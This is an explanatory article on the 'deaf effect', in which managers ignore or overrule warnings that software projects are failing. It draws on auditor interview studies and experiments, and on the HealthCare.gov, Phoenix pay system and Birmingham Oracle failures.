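# The deaf effect: why managers ignore reported bad news on software projects

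## What is the deaf effect, and how was it identified?

The deaf effect occurs when someone reports to a manager that a project is failing, but the manager does not hear the report, ignores it or overrules it, and the project continues. Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations build and use computer systems, named the effect in the late 1990s after interviewing auditors who checked on software projects. Most research since then has also studied auditors reporting bad news about software projects to managers.

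One of those auditors wrote report after report about a troubled project and took the matter as high in the company as it would go. The executives took the auditor out to lunch, said how much they appreciated the work, and added that "we really won't be needing you anymore". They had the power to act but did nothing about the project. This account, Case #508 in Keil's (1998) *Blowing the Whistle*, is one of the clearest examples of the deaf effect in the literature.

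### Deafness, silence and escalation

The definition that later researchers quote comes from a doctoral dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009). It counts three behaviours as deafness: the decision maker does not hear the report of bad news, ignores it, or overrules it, in each case continuing a failing course of action. A manager who does not hear has received the report but does not register it as a warning. A manager who ignores it understands the warning but does nothing. A manager who overrules it weighs the warning and decides to go on anyway. Managers do this every day, often rightly, so overruling belongs to the deaf effect only if the course of action really was failing. This is easy to tell years later but hard to tell at the time, when dismissing a true warning looks the same as dismissing a false alarm.

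The mum effect occurs one step earlier than the deaf effect. People who know the bad news keep it to themselves, so it never reaches the decision maker. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation To Share Bad News*, calls this reluctance a robust research finding, and psychologists had described it by the 1970s. It seems to have occurred on Confirm, a travel reservation system that a company in the American Airlines group was building for Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car. The project started in 1988 with a budget of $55.7 million and collapsed in 1992 after spending $125 million. The developer's chairman then admitted to the partners that the people running it had "apparently deliberately concealed" important technical problems. If so, the partners had no warning to ignore. A firm can fight this silence by protecting people who speak up, but that doesn't address cases like Case #508, where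 the auditor had already spoken up.

Both effects contribute to escalation of commitment, in which an organisation keeps putting resources into a failing course of action despite negative information about it. Older definitions implied that the decision maker had received that information, which would exclude every project where the bad news never got that far. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) widened the term to cover any project that continues when negative information exists somewhere in the organisation but nobody processes it properly. Subordinates may have concealed the information, a superior may have discounted it, or both. Escalation ends when the organisation stops the project or redirects it, for example by cutting it down to a more manageable piece.

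Since the 1970s, management researchers had explained escalation mostly by studying the decision maker. They pointed to the wish to justify an earlier choice, money already spent, careers that would suffer if a project were cancelled, and the feeling that the project is nearly finished. The deaf effect adds a second person, the one who delivers the warning, so it makes sense to ask who that person is, what the recipient thinks of them and how the two get along. In *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (2016), Sarens and Nuijten, who went on to study eleven such cases, saw this as the concept's main contribution to research on escalation.

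### The interviews with auditors

An information-systems auditor examines an organisation's computer systems and the projects that produce them. Internal auditors are employees, usually in a separate audit department, while external auditors are brought in for a particular task. Mark Keil, a researcher at Georgia State University, chose auditors as sources because monitoring projects is part of their work and because they had less to defend than the people running the projects. A project manager would probably dislike discussing a failure and might give a slanted account of it. In an earlier survey, auditors had generally agreed that detecting and reporting escalation was part of their job, with an average rating of 4.13 on a five-point scale.

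Keil's study drew on 75 auditors who had said in a 1995 mail survey that they would take part in further research. Each telephone interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered a single project the auditor had chosen. The interviews stopped after 42, when new ones no longer turned up anything new. They were mainly about how troubled projects get turned around or sensibly abandoned. Keil and Robey (1999) report that part in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*. They asked the auditors to judge the importance of twelve factors taken from earlier research, and found none that always turned a project around. About 30 of the interviews also included questions about whether anyone had "blown the whistle" on the project, and the deaf effect was identified from the answers.

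The interview answers fell into four patterns. Many auditors said that they or someone else had raised the alarm, and that the warning often worked. In Case #182, an auditor warned that a new system could crash the company's core business processes, and the board cancelled the system. In most of the cases that Keil and Robey examined, senior managers, internal auditors, external consultants or people in similar positions set off the turnaround.

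Other auditors knew of serious trouble and kept quiet. One thought that speaking up would "probably be career suicide". Another had blown the whistle before and ended up unemployed, and now had a house and a family to think about.

In other cases, auditors reported problems and managers disregarded them. In Case #142, the general auditor recommended in many reports that the company kill a system, but senior management let it continue. The auditor in Case #418 tried to quantify how serious the situation was, but thought the executives did not believe it, largely because the head of information systems, the project manager and someone in operations were telling them something different. In Case #200, a vice president assured the chief executive that there was no problem, but the audit team insisted that there was and wrote to executives above the vice president. Going higher can get around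 one deaf manager, but it fails when the most senior managers are also deaf, as in Case #508.

Organisations also differed a good deal in how they treated auditors. Auditors said that banks had large audit departments and executives who listened to them. But at one smaller company, the audit department "was like a joke". Management responded to serious findings by promising a study or a task force, then never followed up. Even within one company, some units wanted auditors to speak up about problems, while others did not want to hear about them.

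Keil used the phrase "deaf effect" for this as early as 1998, and described the effect as less well understood than the mum effect but equally important. Later authors tend to date the term to one of the fuller reports that followed. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, for example, Cuellar (2007) credits a 2001 article.

All of this evidence comes from auditors who volunteered and chose which project to discuss. The managers did not get to explain themselves, so an executive who had good reasons for continuing would appear deaf in these transcripts. The interviews are good evidence that the phenomenon exists and that experienced auditors recognise it, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens and don't show how often the auditor was wrong.

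### Four types of organisation

In 2001 the two researchers crossed the strength of the mum effect with the strength of the deaf effect, which gives four types of organisation:

| | Strong deaf effect | Weak deaf effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong mum effect** | Deaf-dumb-blind: few people report trouble, and managers ignore those who do | Cover-up: managers would listen, but staff hide the trouble |
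| **Weak mum effect** | Ostrich: staff report trouble, and managers prefer not to know | Healthy: staff report trouble, and managers act on it |

In a cover-up organisation, nobody wants to blame a colleague, so project teams protect themselves and their members. In an ostrich organisation, the auditors do their job but become frustrated, then perhaps cynical. A deaf-dumb-blind organisation may well have a formal audit department, but the department does not function. Healthy organisations use bad news about their own performance to correct mistakes.

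The grid is a vocabulary for describing organisations. Nobody counted how many fell into each box, and real companies can occupy several boxes at once, as the auditors' remarks about different units suggest. The two dimensions are probably not independent. Keil cites earlier research on whistle-blowing in which people were especially likely to hold back bad news when they saw senior management as unresponsive. If so, an ostrich organisation will soon drift toward the deaf-dumb-blind box, because staff who learn that nobody listens stop reporting problems, and its executives could then truthfully say that they had received no recent warnings.

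### How common escalation seemed in 2001

According to figures circulating in 2001, 30 to 40% of software projects escalated, cost and schedule overruns on those projects averaged more than 150%, and fewer than a quarter succeeded. These figures appear to come from a survey that Keil and colleagues sent to 2,231 members of an American association of information-systems auditors, of whom 579 replied.

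The researchers estimated how often projects escalate by surveying the 361 respondents who had at least three years of experience and had worked on at least five projects. Respondents said that an average of 1.92 of their last five projects, or 38%, had escalated. They estimated the rate at 30% for all the projects in their careers and 38% for all projects everywhere. The three estimates are close, but they come from the same people and depend on the auditor's judgement that a project kept receiving resources when it should have stopped or changed direction. Projects that escalated did so for 21 months on average, and the longest did so for 255 months.

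Among escalated projects that overran, the average overrun was 156% on budget and 133% on schedule, so only the cost figure exceeds 150%. Auditors judged 23% of the escalated projects completed and successful, against 84% of the comparison projects. Part of this gap comes from how the comparison projects were selected, because the instructions asked for a completed project that had gone smoothly enough for the auditor never to doubt it.

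These figures also cover escalation from any cause, including silence about problems. The deaf effect by definition involves continuing a failing project, so it can be no more common than escalation and may be much less common.

Industry surveys measure project failure more broadly, and their results are similarly poor. Keil and colleagues cite a 1995 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy, on more than 8,000 software projects, of which 16% finished on time and on budget. Sarens and Nuijten cite figures published in 2007, in which 19% of projects failed outright, another 46% ran over cost or time or did not meet the customer's needs, and the remaining 35% avoided these problems. Surveys like these count useful systems that arrive late alongside systems that nobody could use, so they reveal little about how many projects should have been stopped.

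### How a role-playing experiment works

Interviews cannot show what causes the deaf effect, because the cases differ in too many ways at once. For example, an auditor nobody believed may also have worked at a small company with an obstinate vice president. Experimenters deal with this by writing a story about a project, changing one or two paragraphs of it, and asking people what they would do.

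*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* describes one such experiment. In the last 20 minutes of their classes, 93 postgraduate accounting students at a Belgian university read that they owned an information technology project at an insurance company. A Mr Johnson from internal audit had found serious problems and recommended changing course. In some versions of the story, he had a long history of working against project teams and embarrassing project owners, and was "an opponent who is not to be trusted". In others, he had a history of helping teams manage risks, and managers treated him as a trusted partner. The versions also differed in how much support top management gave the auditors. There were four versions in all, and the researchers assigned each student to one at random. The students then decided whether to continue the project as planned.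 Seventy-eight gave usable answers, or roughly 20 per version.

Because the students are randomly assigned to the four versions, cautious and reckless students should be spread about evenly across them. If more students press on after hearing from the untrusted Mr Johnson, the description of him is the likely reason. Experiments on the messenger's credibility use a similar design, beginning with *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006).

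Students of 22 with three months of work experience may not respond to warnings as executives do. The justification given for using students in the Belgian experiment is that they process information in very similar ways to managers, and that an earlier deaf-effect experiment had given consistent results with students and practitioners. However, Sarens and Nuijten cite a comparison of managers and students by Chang and Ho (2004), in which senior managers in particular tended to disregard unfavourable information when a project was nearly finished. Participants of either kind have also spent no money and made no promises to a board. If anything, I would expect that to make warnings easier to accept in an experiment than at work, though the size of the difference is unknown.

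### How to read a path coefficient

Many results in this field come as path coefficients. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow for each supposed influence, and statistical software puts a number on each arrow. In the model that Cuellar tested on 105 undergraduates, one arrow runs from the messenger's credibility to the perceived relevance of the warning, and another from perceived relevance to the decision about the project. For the decision, a simplified version looks like this:

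decision to continue = *b*₁ × perceived relevance + *b*₂ × perceived risk + everything else

The path coefficients are *b*₁ and *b*₂. Researchers normally measure every variable in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose that *b*₁ is −0.50 (an invented figure, like the others here). If two people see the same risk but one finds the warning more relevant by one standard deviation, that person will score, on average, half a standard deviation lower on willingness to continue.

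A plus sign means that the two things rise together, and a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises. The sign doesn't show whether the relationship is good or bad, and it depends on how the researcher framed the outcome. If a study measures willingness to stop the project instead of willingness to continue it, the same −0.50 becomes +0.50, so the reader has to check which one the study measured.

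The coefficient usually lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no relationship. When only one arrow leads to an outcome, the square of its coefficient is the share of the outcome's variation it accounts for, so a coefficient of 0.40 accounts for 16%. An indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate step, is the product of the coefficients for each step. If credibility raises relevance by 0.40 and relevance lowers willingness to continue by 0.50, the indirect effect of credibility on willingness to continue is 0.40 × −0.50, or −0.20.

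An arrow in a diagram represents only a proposed cause. Cuellar's experiment varied credibility at random, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that credibility had an effect. The evidence for relevance is weaker because participants rated it themselves. Someone who had already decided to launch the system might well have rated the warning irrelevant afterwards, which would produce the same coefficient as if the rating had influenced the decision.

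## What do managers do when they turn a deaf ear?

Managers who turn a deaf ear tend to cancel meetings, send the auditor to talk to somebody else, ask for newer data, or say thank you and carry on. Sarens and Nuijten found all of these reactions when they interviewed senior internal auditors in the Netherlands about eleven projects on which managers had not listened to them. Managers who ignore a warning rarely say that they have considered it and rejected it.

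The researchers used their large network among internal auditors to look for people who had experienced the deaf effect. Each auditor chose one project that they could easily recall and on which they had delivered the warning themselves. All had at least ten years' experience, and most had more than twenty. Nine of the cases came from financial companies and two from a public transport company. None of the auditors worked under the manager they warned, since a manager may treat a subordinate's warning differently from an outsider's. All followed the standards of the internal audit profession, which the researchers took as a sign that they were credible messengers.

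The interview questions were open, and each interview produced six to ten pages of transcript. The researchers marked every passage that indicated deafness and sorted them under the three behaviours in Cuellar's definition: not hearing, ignoring and overruling. They also marked every action that seemed to bring the auditor and the manager closer together or move them further apart.

### Not hearing, ignoring and overruling

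In case 1, a financial company was moving two computer operations centres to a single site. The director of IT operations had an impressive record and had recently joined from a consulting firm. He was busy with emergencies in the existing systems. Meetings fell through, and he stopped answering the auditor's phone calls. When the auditor asked a colleague to try, the director was on the phone "in two seconds".

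Sarens and Nuijten classify this as not hearing, because the auditor could not reach the director to explain the problem. That is a little generous, since a director who answers a colleague's call but not the auditor's probably has a fair idea of what the auditor wants to say. Case 3 looks more like simple inattention. An interim manager, new to the company, gave a project no time because he trusted its project manager and had other projects to look after.

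The executive in case 11 limited his meetings with the auditor to ten minutes. He said nobody else had told him of any problems and referred the auditor to the project team. Managers in six of the eleven cases redirected the auditor like this, to a project manager or a supplier. This can return the warning to the people it is about, even though it sounds like ordinary delegation. In case 11, the project manager's pay depended heavily on finishing on schedule, so she had a strong reason to play down anything that might cause a delay.

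In case 7, the manager justified ignoring the warning by disputing the auditors' competence. He was responsible for a capacity management system at the public transport company and depended on two departments he did not control. He had hoped to use the audit to get better work out of them. When the auditors raised concerns, he told the chief audit executive that the matter was very complicated and that auditors lacked the knowledge and skills to judge it.

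The director in case 1 instead asked how the auditor could know anything from such a distance, and said the auditor's source was badly informed. Auditors have to keep some distance from a project to report on it independently, so a manager could object to almost any auditor's distance. Managers disputed the auditor's credibility in five of the eleven cases, even though the researchers had tried to select only credible auditors.

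Overruling a warning suggests rejecting it openly. An executive in case 2 did something like this, disagreeing with the auditors and causing a good deal of turbulence in the company. Other managers used procedure instead. In case 6, a financial company was redesigning its payment processes, and the auditor wrote a note raising major concerns. The project's steering committee put off discussing the note until it needed updating, so the auditor had to collect new data and interview project staff again. A careful auditor can hardly refuse, but the project continues in the meantime, and the new note may soon be out of date as well.

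In cases 2 and 8, managers did not respond to the auditor's report. The findings could not become official without a response, so they stayed pending. The chief audit executive in case 8 was still waiting for one when interviewed.

### Case 10, from warning to outcome

The managers in case 10 were polite. A subsidiary of a financial company was redesigning the system and processes it used to manage its insurance portfolio. The project executive, an experienced director at the subsidiary, had a lot to lose, because if the redesign failed, the subsidiary's business would close and other companies could take over the portfolio.

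The auditor had worked closely with the project, and its managers valued his expertise. When he raised his concerns, the manager thanked him and promised to take note of them. The company's risk director invited him to his office, listened kindly and said that he wanted to stay informed. None of this affected the project, and it took the auditor a while to understand that he was "just talking to a wall".

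The auditor eventually returned to his formal role and reported that the project would not deliver what was originally promised. The programme manager phoned him and threatened to ruin his career if he kept telling superiors this. But the auditor's concerns reached head office through the regular procedures, and top executives there halted the project. The subsidiary's business closed, and the director retired early.

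A deaf ear is probably harder to recognise when managers are polite than when they refuse to listen. An auditor whose calls go unanswered knows something is wrong and can try another route, but this auditor thought for some time that his warning was having an effect. He came to believe that the managers had used the meetings to keep him from influencing the project. They may have, but the risk director could also have been sincere and unable to change anything.

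The project executive's position is easier to understand because stopping the project meant the end of the business, so even a poor chance of finishing the project may have looked better to him. Head office had other businesses to consider and could reasonably reach a different decision from the same warning.

### How the cases ended

| Case | Project | What happened to the project | What happened to the managers |
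|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move of two computer operations centres | Stopped | IT director lost his post |
| 2 | Risk-monitoring system | Changed course | Responsible managers lost their posts |
| 3 | Platform connecting critical applications | Changed course after a second opinion | No change reported |
| 4 | Insurance processing system | Changed course after a long delay | Executives avoided losing face |
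| 5 | Customer information system | Stopped when top executives cut its budget | No change reported |
| 6 | Redesign of payment processes | Changed course after the director of payments stepped in | IT project manager lost the post |
| 7 | Capacity management system for public transport | Project executive took action after a discussion at executive level | No change reported |
| 8 | New access point in a transport network | No follow-up on an agreement to improve project standards | No change reported |
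| 9 | Changes to a key management system for payments | Went ahead, with auditors closely monitoring the risks | No change reported |
| 10 | Insurance portfolio system | Stopped by order of head office | Executive director retired early |
| 11 | Risk governance systems after a merger | Changed course | Project manager lost her post; executive director lost his and retired early |

Three projects stopped and five changed course. In four of those eight cases, at least one manager lost a post. These outcomes show that the auditors or someone else eventually persuaded people with more power, not that the auditors were right. Case 3 is the only one in which Sarens and Nuijten report a second opinion that confirmed the auditor's concerns.

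Case 9 is the hardest to call a failing project. The auditors decided to watch its risks closely rather than try to stop it, and they handed the monitoring back once the company had put the changes in place. Their involvement may have prevented a failure, or the project may have been sounder than they had feared.

The working paper also contradicts itself about case 3. In their list of cases, which the table here follows, Sarens and Nuijten say that the project changed course and that the auditor and manager worked together better afterwards. But in their discussion, they say that the case had no clear resolution and that the auditor and manager came to see each other as opponents.

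### What the auditors did next

All eleven auditors took their concerns higher in the organisation. Eight used their power and authority, seven switched from informal to formal communication, and six offered more evidence and arguments. Five shifted the discussion from the details to the formal rating in their report.

The auditors also described how these steps affected their relationship with the manager. Going higher pushed the two apart in six cases, made no difference in three and brought them closer in two. More evidence did little better, bringing them closer in two cases, making no difference in three and pushing them apart in three. Informal contact had the best results. The relationship moved toward partnership in five of the six cases in which someone switched to it. The auditor in case 2 described this contact as walking into each other's rooms and continuing to talk, rather than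 having dinner together.

Using authority never brought an auditor and a manager closer. However, auditors may have used it mainly when the relationship was already going badly, in which case it did not necessarily harm the relationship. Most auditors also tried several things on the same project, so it's hard to tell which had an effect.

The 2016 paper lists fourteen kinds of behaviour by auditors and managers. In *Partners or opponents*, Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019) grouped the auditors' actions into three categories. Two of these relate to the two roles an internal auditor can play, inspector and consultant. An inspector checks on managers and reports what they have done wrong, while a consultant helps them do better. The researchers also followed the order in which each auditor acted, and found three patterns in how the relationship between auditor and manager changed until the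 manager's deafness was overcome.

Nuijten and colleagues examined ten cases, and the 2016 paper examined eleven. Both studies involved Sarens and Nuijten and used in-depth interviews with auditors, so the cases probably overlap. The two papers should not be counted as evidence from twenty-one separate projects.

### Partners and opponents

How a manager interpreted an auditor's actions depended partly on what each expected of the other. Sarens and Nuijten therefore asked whether the auditor saw himself as the manager's partner or opponent, and whether the manager saw him as a partner or opponent. This gave them four ways the relationship could develop.

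In case 11, both sides accepted that the auditor was an opponent, or a kind of police officer. He had previously worked for an organisation that treated him as a partner, and was frustrated by how easily managers there disregarded serious concerns. At his new company, people who disregarded audit findings could easily lose their jobs. He said the role made him effective, though not popular. Even so, the executive ignored severe findings until the auditor took them to the top of the company. The threat of dismissal did not prevent the deaf effect, though it may have helped to end it.

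The auditors in cases 1, 3 and 7 thought of themselves as partners, while the managers saw them as opponents. When rejected, these auditors tended to supply more detail, assuming the manager would appreciate the help. But the manager in case 3 had not read the auditor's note and asked why the auditor was bothering him with details. The auditor in case 7 had thought he was helping and was shocked when the manager told him he was harming the organisation. All three eventually used their authority or went to someone more senior, but they regarded these managers as exceptions and still hoped to be partners on later projects. The chief audit executive in case 8 recognised the attitude in his own staff and said it was naive of them to expect managers to celebrate them for giving unsatisfactory ratings.

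Partnership caused a different problem in cases 6, 9 and 10. The auditors had become closely involved in the daily work of the project, and the managers valued their help. In case 9, for example, the auditor had stepped in to ensure a minimum level of security because the project manager was paying too little attention to it. The auditors then realised that their job required them to report on whether the project should continue at all, and the managers saw this as a betrayal by a former partner. Case 6 fits this pattern poorly because, according to the paper's list of cases, the managers saw the auditor as more of a partner by the end.

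The partnership held in cases 2, 4, 5 and 8, where auditors and managers could concentrate on what the organisation needed. In case 4, a small group of directors met in a setting they trusted and put aside their earlier positions. They stopped asking why the trouble had happened and worked out what to do next. In cases 2 and 8, auditors and managers had already held strategy sessions about how much risk the organisation should take, using real and hypothetical examples. These sessions gave them a basis for discussion when the disagreement came. But case 8 is the one with no follow-up, so a good relationship can survive without anyone dealing with the problem the auditor reported.

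Sarens and Nuijten conclude that auditors and managers should make clear in advance how they see each other, and that the police-officer role sometimes works. The second conclusion contrasts with the audit profession's frequent recommendation of partnership, but it rests mainly on case 11. They also say they cannot tell whether a poor relationship causes the deaf effect or results from it. The experiment with Mr Johnson avoids this problem by assigning the relationship at random.

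### What the auditors' accounts leave out

The researchers interviewed auditors partly because auditors were easier to reach than project executives and partly because the researchers, like Keil, expected them to be more objective. The expectation of objectivity is less convincing for cases 9 and 10, in which the auditors had become closely involved. Any auditor may also prefer to remember having been right. Sarens and Nuijten acknowledge that memories can be inaccurate and suggest that later studies compare interviews with documents such as audit reports and managers' replies.

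As in Keil's interviews, the managers did not give their side. A manager can reasonably want recent data before a committee discusses a note about a fast-changing project. The auditors in case 7 may really have misunderstood a complicated system.

A bigger problem is that each auditor deliberately picked a project that represented the deaf effect. Sarens and Nuijten acknowledge in a footnote that this left out cases in which the auditor took no action, cases in which the auditor turned out to be badly informed, and cases in which the manager ignored the advice and the project succeeded.

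Like Keil's interviews, the study cannot show how often the auditors were wrong. It also cannot show whether the behaviour it describes is a sign of a failing project. Suppose auditors at a company give 100 warnings, of which 30 are correct and 70 are false alarms. Managers avoid the auditors' calls after 15 of the correct warnings and 35 of the false alarms. That is half the time in both groups, so an unanswered call does not help predict whether a project is failing. But a researcher who asks only for examples of the deaf effect will hear about only the 15 correct warnings, so unanswered calls will always seem to go with failing projects.

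Sarens and Nuijten suggest that symptoms of the deaf effect could serve as an early warning of escalation. To test this, researchers would need to record how managers respond to all of an auditor's warnings, including the mistaken ones.

It is hard to say what works, because the sample has no auditors who stayed quiet to compare with those who acted. Most of the eleven projects stopped or changed course after the auditor took the warning to someone more senior, but some might have changed course anyway as their problems became more obvious. The sample may also leave out auditors who went to someone more senior and suffered for it. The researchers interviewed senior people who had stayed in the profession for ten years or more, and an auditor who lost a job over a warning, as one of Keil's interviewees did, would have been less likely to be among them.

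## Which public project failures followed warnings that were dismissed?

HealthCare.gov in the United States and the Phoenix pay system in Canada failed after the people in charge received detailed warnings. Birmingham City Council's Oracle system also failed badly, but the evidence points more to staff holding back bad news. At the London Stock Exchange, which abandoned its Taurus project in 1993, the chief executive reported the bad news himself, and his colleagues would not believe it.

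Official reviews have an advantage over interviews with auditors. Investigators can read emails and reports written before anyone knew how the project would end, and they can question managers as well as the people who warned them.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 as the website where people in 36 American states could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ran the project, and CGI Federal held the main contract to build the site. The site began to fail within two hours of opening, and only six people applied and chose a plan that day.

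The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people and reviewed thousands of documents. Its investigators counted 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, each with substantial detail about what was wrong. All 18 went formally to senior leaders or project managers at CMS, so silence cannot be the whole explanation. The main warnings from inside and outside the agency were these:

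| Date | Who warned | Warning | Who received it | What CMS did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2012 | CGI Federal, in weekly status reports | Late decisions about requirements were delaying the build | CMS staff | Kept changing the requirements |
| June–October 2012 | A technical adviser, in six reports | Detailed problems found in project documents | CMS administrator and other leaders | Named a project leader in early 2013 but did not formally announce it |
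| 2012–2013 | TurningPoint Global Solutions, in 11 reports | Many coding defects and poor planning for capacity | CMS technical staff only | Noted poor performance but issued no corrective action plan |
| March–April 2013 | McKinsey, in four briefings | Changing requirements, little time for testing, nobody in charge | Senior CMS, HHS and White House officials | Kept the launch date |
| September 2013 | CMS's chief information security officer | Incomplete security testing | CMS administrator and other senior officials | Authorised the site for six months |

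McKinsey's warning reached senior officials. According to The Day's *Consultants warned of risks before HealthCare.gov's launch*, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and the head of CMS, Marilyn Tavenner, attended a briefing on 4 April 2013. Two White House officials attended another on 8 April. The consultants suggested appointing a single leader and fully testing a first version of the site before finishing the rest.

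CMS and its technical lead gave different accounts of how the agency responded to McKinsey's findings. A spokeswoman quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *HealthCare.gov* said that the agency took "concrete action to address potential risks". But Henry Chao, the deputy chief information officer, testified that nobody had briefed him on the findings and that he knew of no changes made in response. Tavenner had told him to deliver a system on 1 October, according to Nextgov's *Consultants warned administration about flawed HealthCare.gov business plan* (2013).

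The HHS Office of Inspector General found that CMS tried to act on warnings but did so badly. For example, the new project leader was the agency's chief operating officer, who already had a very large job and received no clear responsibilities for this one. McKinsey's consultants had not examined any code or assessed whether to postpone the launch, so officials could accept all their advice and still keep the date.

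An earlier dispute about a database shows how hard it can be to judge afterwards whether a warning was right. In January 2012, CGI Federal told CMS that it had little experience with the MarkLogic database and that using it could delay the site. CMS ordered the company to use it anyway and to get help from MarkLogic staff. CGI Federal repeated its concerns in February. People at both organisations later agreed that the database had caused problems throughout the build. However, another contractor used MarkLogic for a different part of the system without the same trouble, apparently because it hired enough MarkLogic specialists. CGI Federal never did, according to staff at CMS and MarkLogic, so its warning came true partly because it did not follow CMS's instructions.

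The clearest case of overruling came just before the launch. Teresa Fryer, the chief information security officer, raised concerns on 20 September 2013 about incomplete security testing. Officials planned to reduce the risk through further testing and continuous monitoring. Fryer considered the plan but still recommended refusing permission to operate, because nobody could reduce risks that testing had not yet identified. On 27 September, she signed a document acknowledging the risk but made clear that she disagreed with the decision. Tavenner authorised the site the same day.

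Fryer's account comes from the House Oversight Committee's *HealthCare.gov Launch* (2014), a press release from a Republican-led committee hostile to the law. But it quotes her interview at length, and the inspector general also reports that the security chief raised concerns and that Tavenner signed. The site failed on 1 October because of software faults and too little capacity, which were not the problems Fryer had warned about. The committee describes one later incident in which the site disclosed a user's personal information. CMS carried out more security testing in December and granted a full one-year authorisation in March 2014, so the decision to sign is a less obvious mistake than the decision to keep building on unsettled requirements.

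### What the leaders of HealthCare.gov did not hear

Other bad news about HealthCare.gov never reached senior leaders. By the summer of 2013, technical staff at CMS were avoiding reporting problems, mainly because they believed they would eventually succeed and saw little benefit in causing alarm. They were also too busy to answer executives' questions. Technology leaders at HHS asked for more information but did not get it. CGI Federal's managers had kept to the usual chain of command and later wished they had been "more emphatic".

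Even formal written warnings could fail to reach the person who needed them. Chao said he had not seen a 3 September memo about six security risks, two of them high, according to California Healthline's *CMS Official Unaware of Potential Security Risks With Federal Exchange*. Days before the launch, Fryer wrote a memo saying she lacked confidence in the site's security, but she never sent it.

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an article about how project problems take executives by surprise, opens with HealthCare.gov. The example is fair, but the project's leaders had also received many warnings. The agency had both a strong mum effect and a strong deaf effect, which makes it a deaf-dumb-blind organisation in the 2001 grid.

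No one in CMS's leadership formally discussed delaying the launch. Some staff and contractors wrongly thought the law required the website to open on 1 October, when it only required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CMS had also fixed problems with Medicare's prescription drug benefit after its launch, and expected to do the same with the website. Negative reports had become so common that, in the investigators' view, they no longer alerted anyone.

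People outside CMS saw the danger more clearly, but they looked late. On 27 September, four days before the launch, HHS chief information officer Frank Baitman wrote to a colleague, "Frankly, it's worse than I imagined!" The two considered opening the site to a limited group first, according to Nextgov's *Issa report paints picture of strife, factionalism in run-up to HealthCare.gov launch* (2014).

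By early 2014, the estimated value of six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million. Some of the increase covered work that CMS added along the way, but some paid contractors to correct defects. HealthCare.gov was a failed launch rather than a failed project, because the agency and a team of outside experts had the site working for large numbers of people within two months. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

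### The Phoenix pay system

Phoenix, which replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 Canadian government employees, did not recover as quickly. Three executives at Public Services and Procurement Canada, a federal department, were responsible for delivering it. The Deputy Minister, the department's most senior civil servant, was responsible for making sure the project had oversight. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) gives an unusually clear account of the sequence of events, partly because the auditors analysed the emails of ten senior executives.

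In spring 2012, IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost 274 million Canadian dollars to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the ability to process retroactive pay, and dropped some of the testing. In June 2015, they cancelled a trial with one department, rather than postponing it, because Phoenix still had major defects and a later trial would have delayed the launch.

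The department also had figures showing that its plan was not working. It expected each pay adviser at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, to handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix and 400 afterwards. In July 2015, it knew that each adviser could handle only about 150. The executives did not hire more advisers or lower the target.

Other departments warned of problems in the final weeks. In January 2016, departments reported on their readiness checklists that errors in transferred data put hundreds of employees at risk of receiving the wrong pay or none. Later that month, 14 departments and agencies told Public Services and Procurement Canada that they had significant concerns, including incomplete and unsuccessful testing.

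The Phoenix executives and their colleagues answered on 29 January, at a meeting of more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers. They said they had solved the problems or had procedures to deal with them, and that staff could work around Phoenix's more than 100 outstanding defects by hand. They also said waiting would be risky, because the department lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running and might not get another chance to launch for a long time.

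The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which gives departments direction on pay policy, had already hired the consultancy Gartner in response to departments' worries. On 11 February, Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler payrolls and running the old system in parallel. The Secretariat passed the report to Public Services and Procurement Canada before the launch, but the Phoenix executives did not consider its findings. On 18 February, they told the Deputy Minister that everything was ready. The first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on 24 February, and the other 67 followed on 21 April.

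The executives had therefore overruled one warning and ignored another. Nobody told the Deputy Minister about Gartner's findings or the other serious problems, and every committee that might have informed him reported through the same three executives. They did not necessarily intend to deceive him. The Auditor General of Canada doubted that they fully understood how bad the problems were, and they may have seen little reason to pass on warnings they had already dismissed.

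Two other ways for warnings to reach the Deputy Minister failed. The department's files showed plans for four internal audits of Phoenix, but its auditors carried out none. The department did commission a review from an outside company, S.i. Systems, which finished it on 27 January. However, the Phoenix executives approved the questions and the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers' findings included significant concerns about security and untested contingency plans, but they concluded that Phoenix was ready.

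About 30% of employees paid through Phoenix had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, and 51% did a year later. By the end of June 2017, errors had left more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments outstanding. The government had expected Phoenix to save about $70 million a year, but it cost hundreds of millions instead.

### Birmingham's Oracle system

Birmingham City Council moved its finance and human resources work to Oracle software in April 2022. For more than two years afterwards, its finance team had to do a great deal of manual work to account for cash and income. In September 2023, the council issued a section 114 notice, the formal declaration that an English council cannot meet its spending commitments from its income.

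The council's external auditors, Grant Thornton, published their review in February 2025. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*, they found a culture in which "either bad news was not welcome" or officers felt uncomfortable giving it. Not welcoming bad news would encourage the deaf effect, while officers' discomfort in giving it describes the mum effect. Mark Stocks, one of the auditors, told councillors on 5 March 2025 that there had been "an optimism bias" and that "nobody took ownership", Computer Weekly reported.

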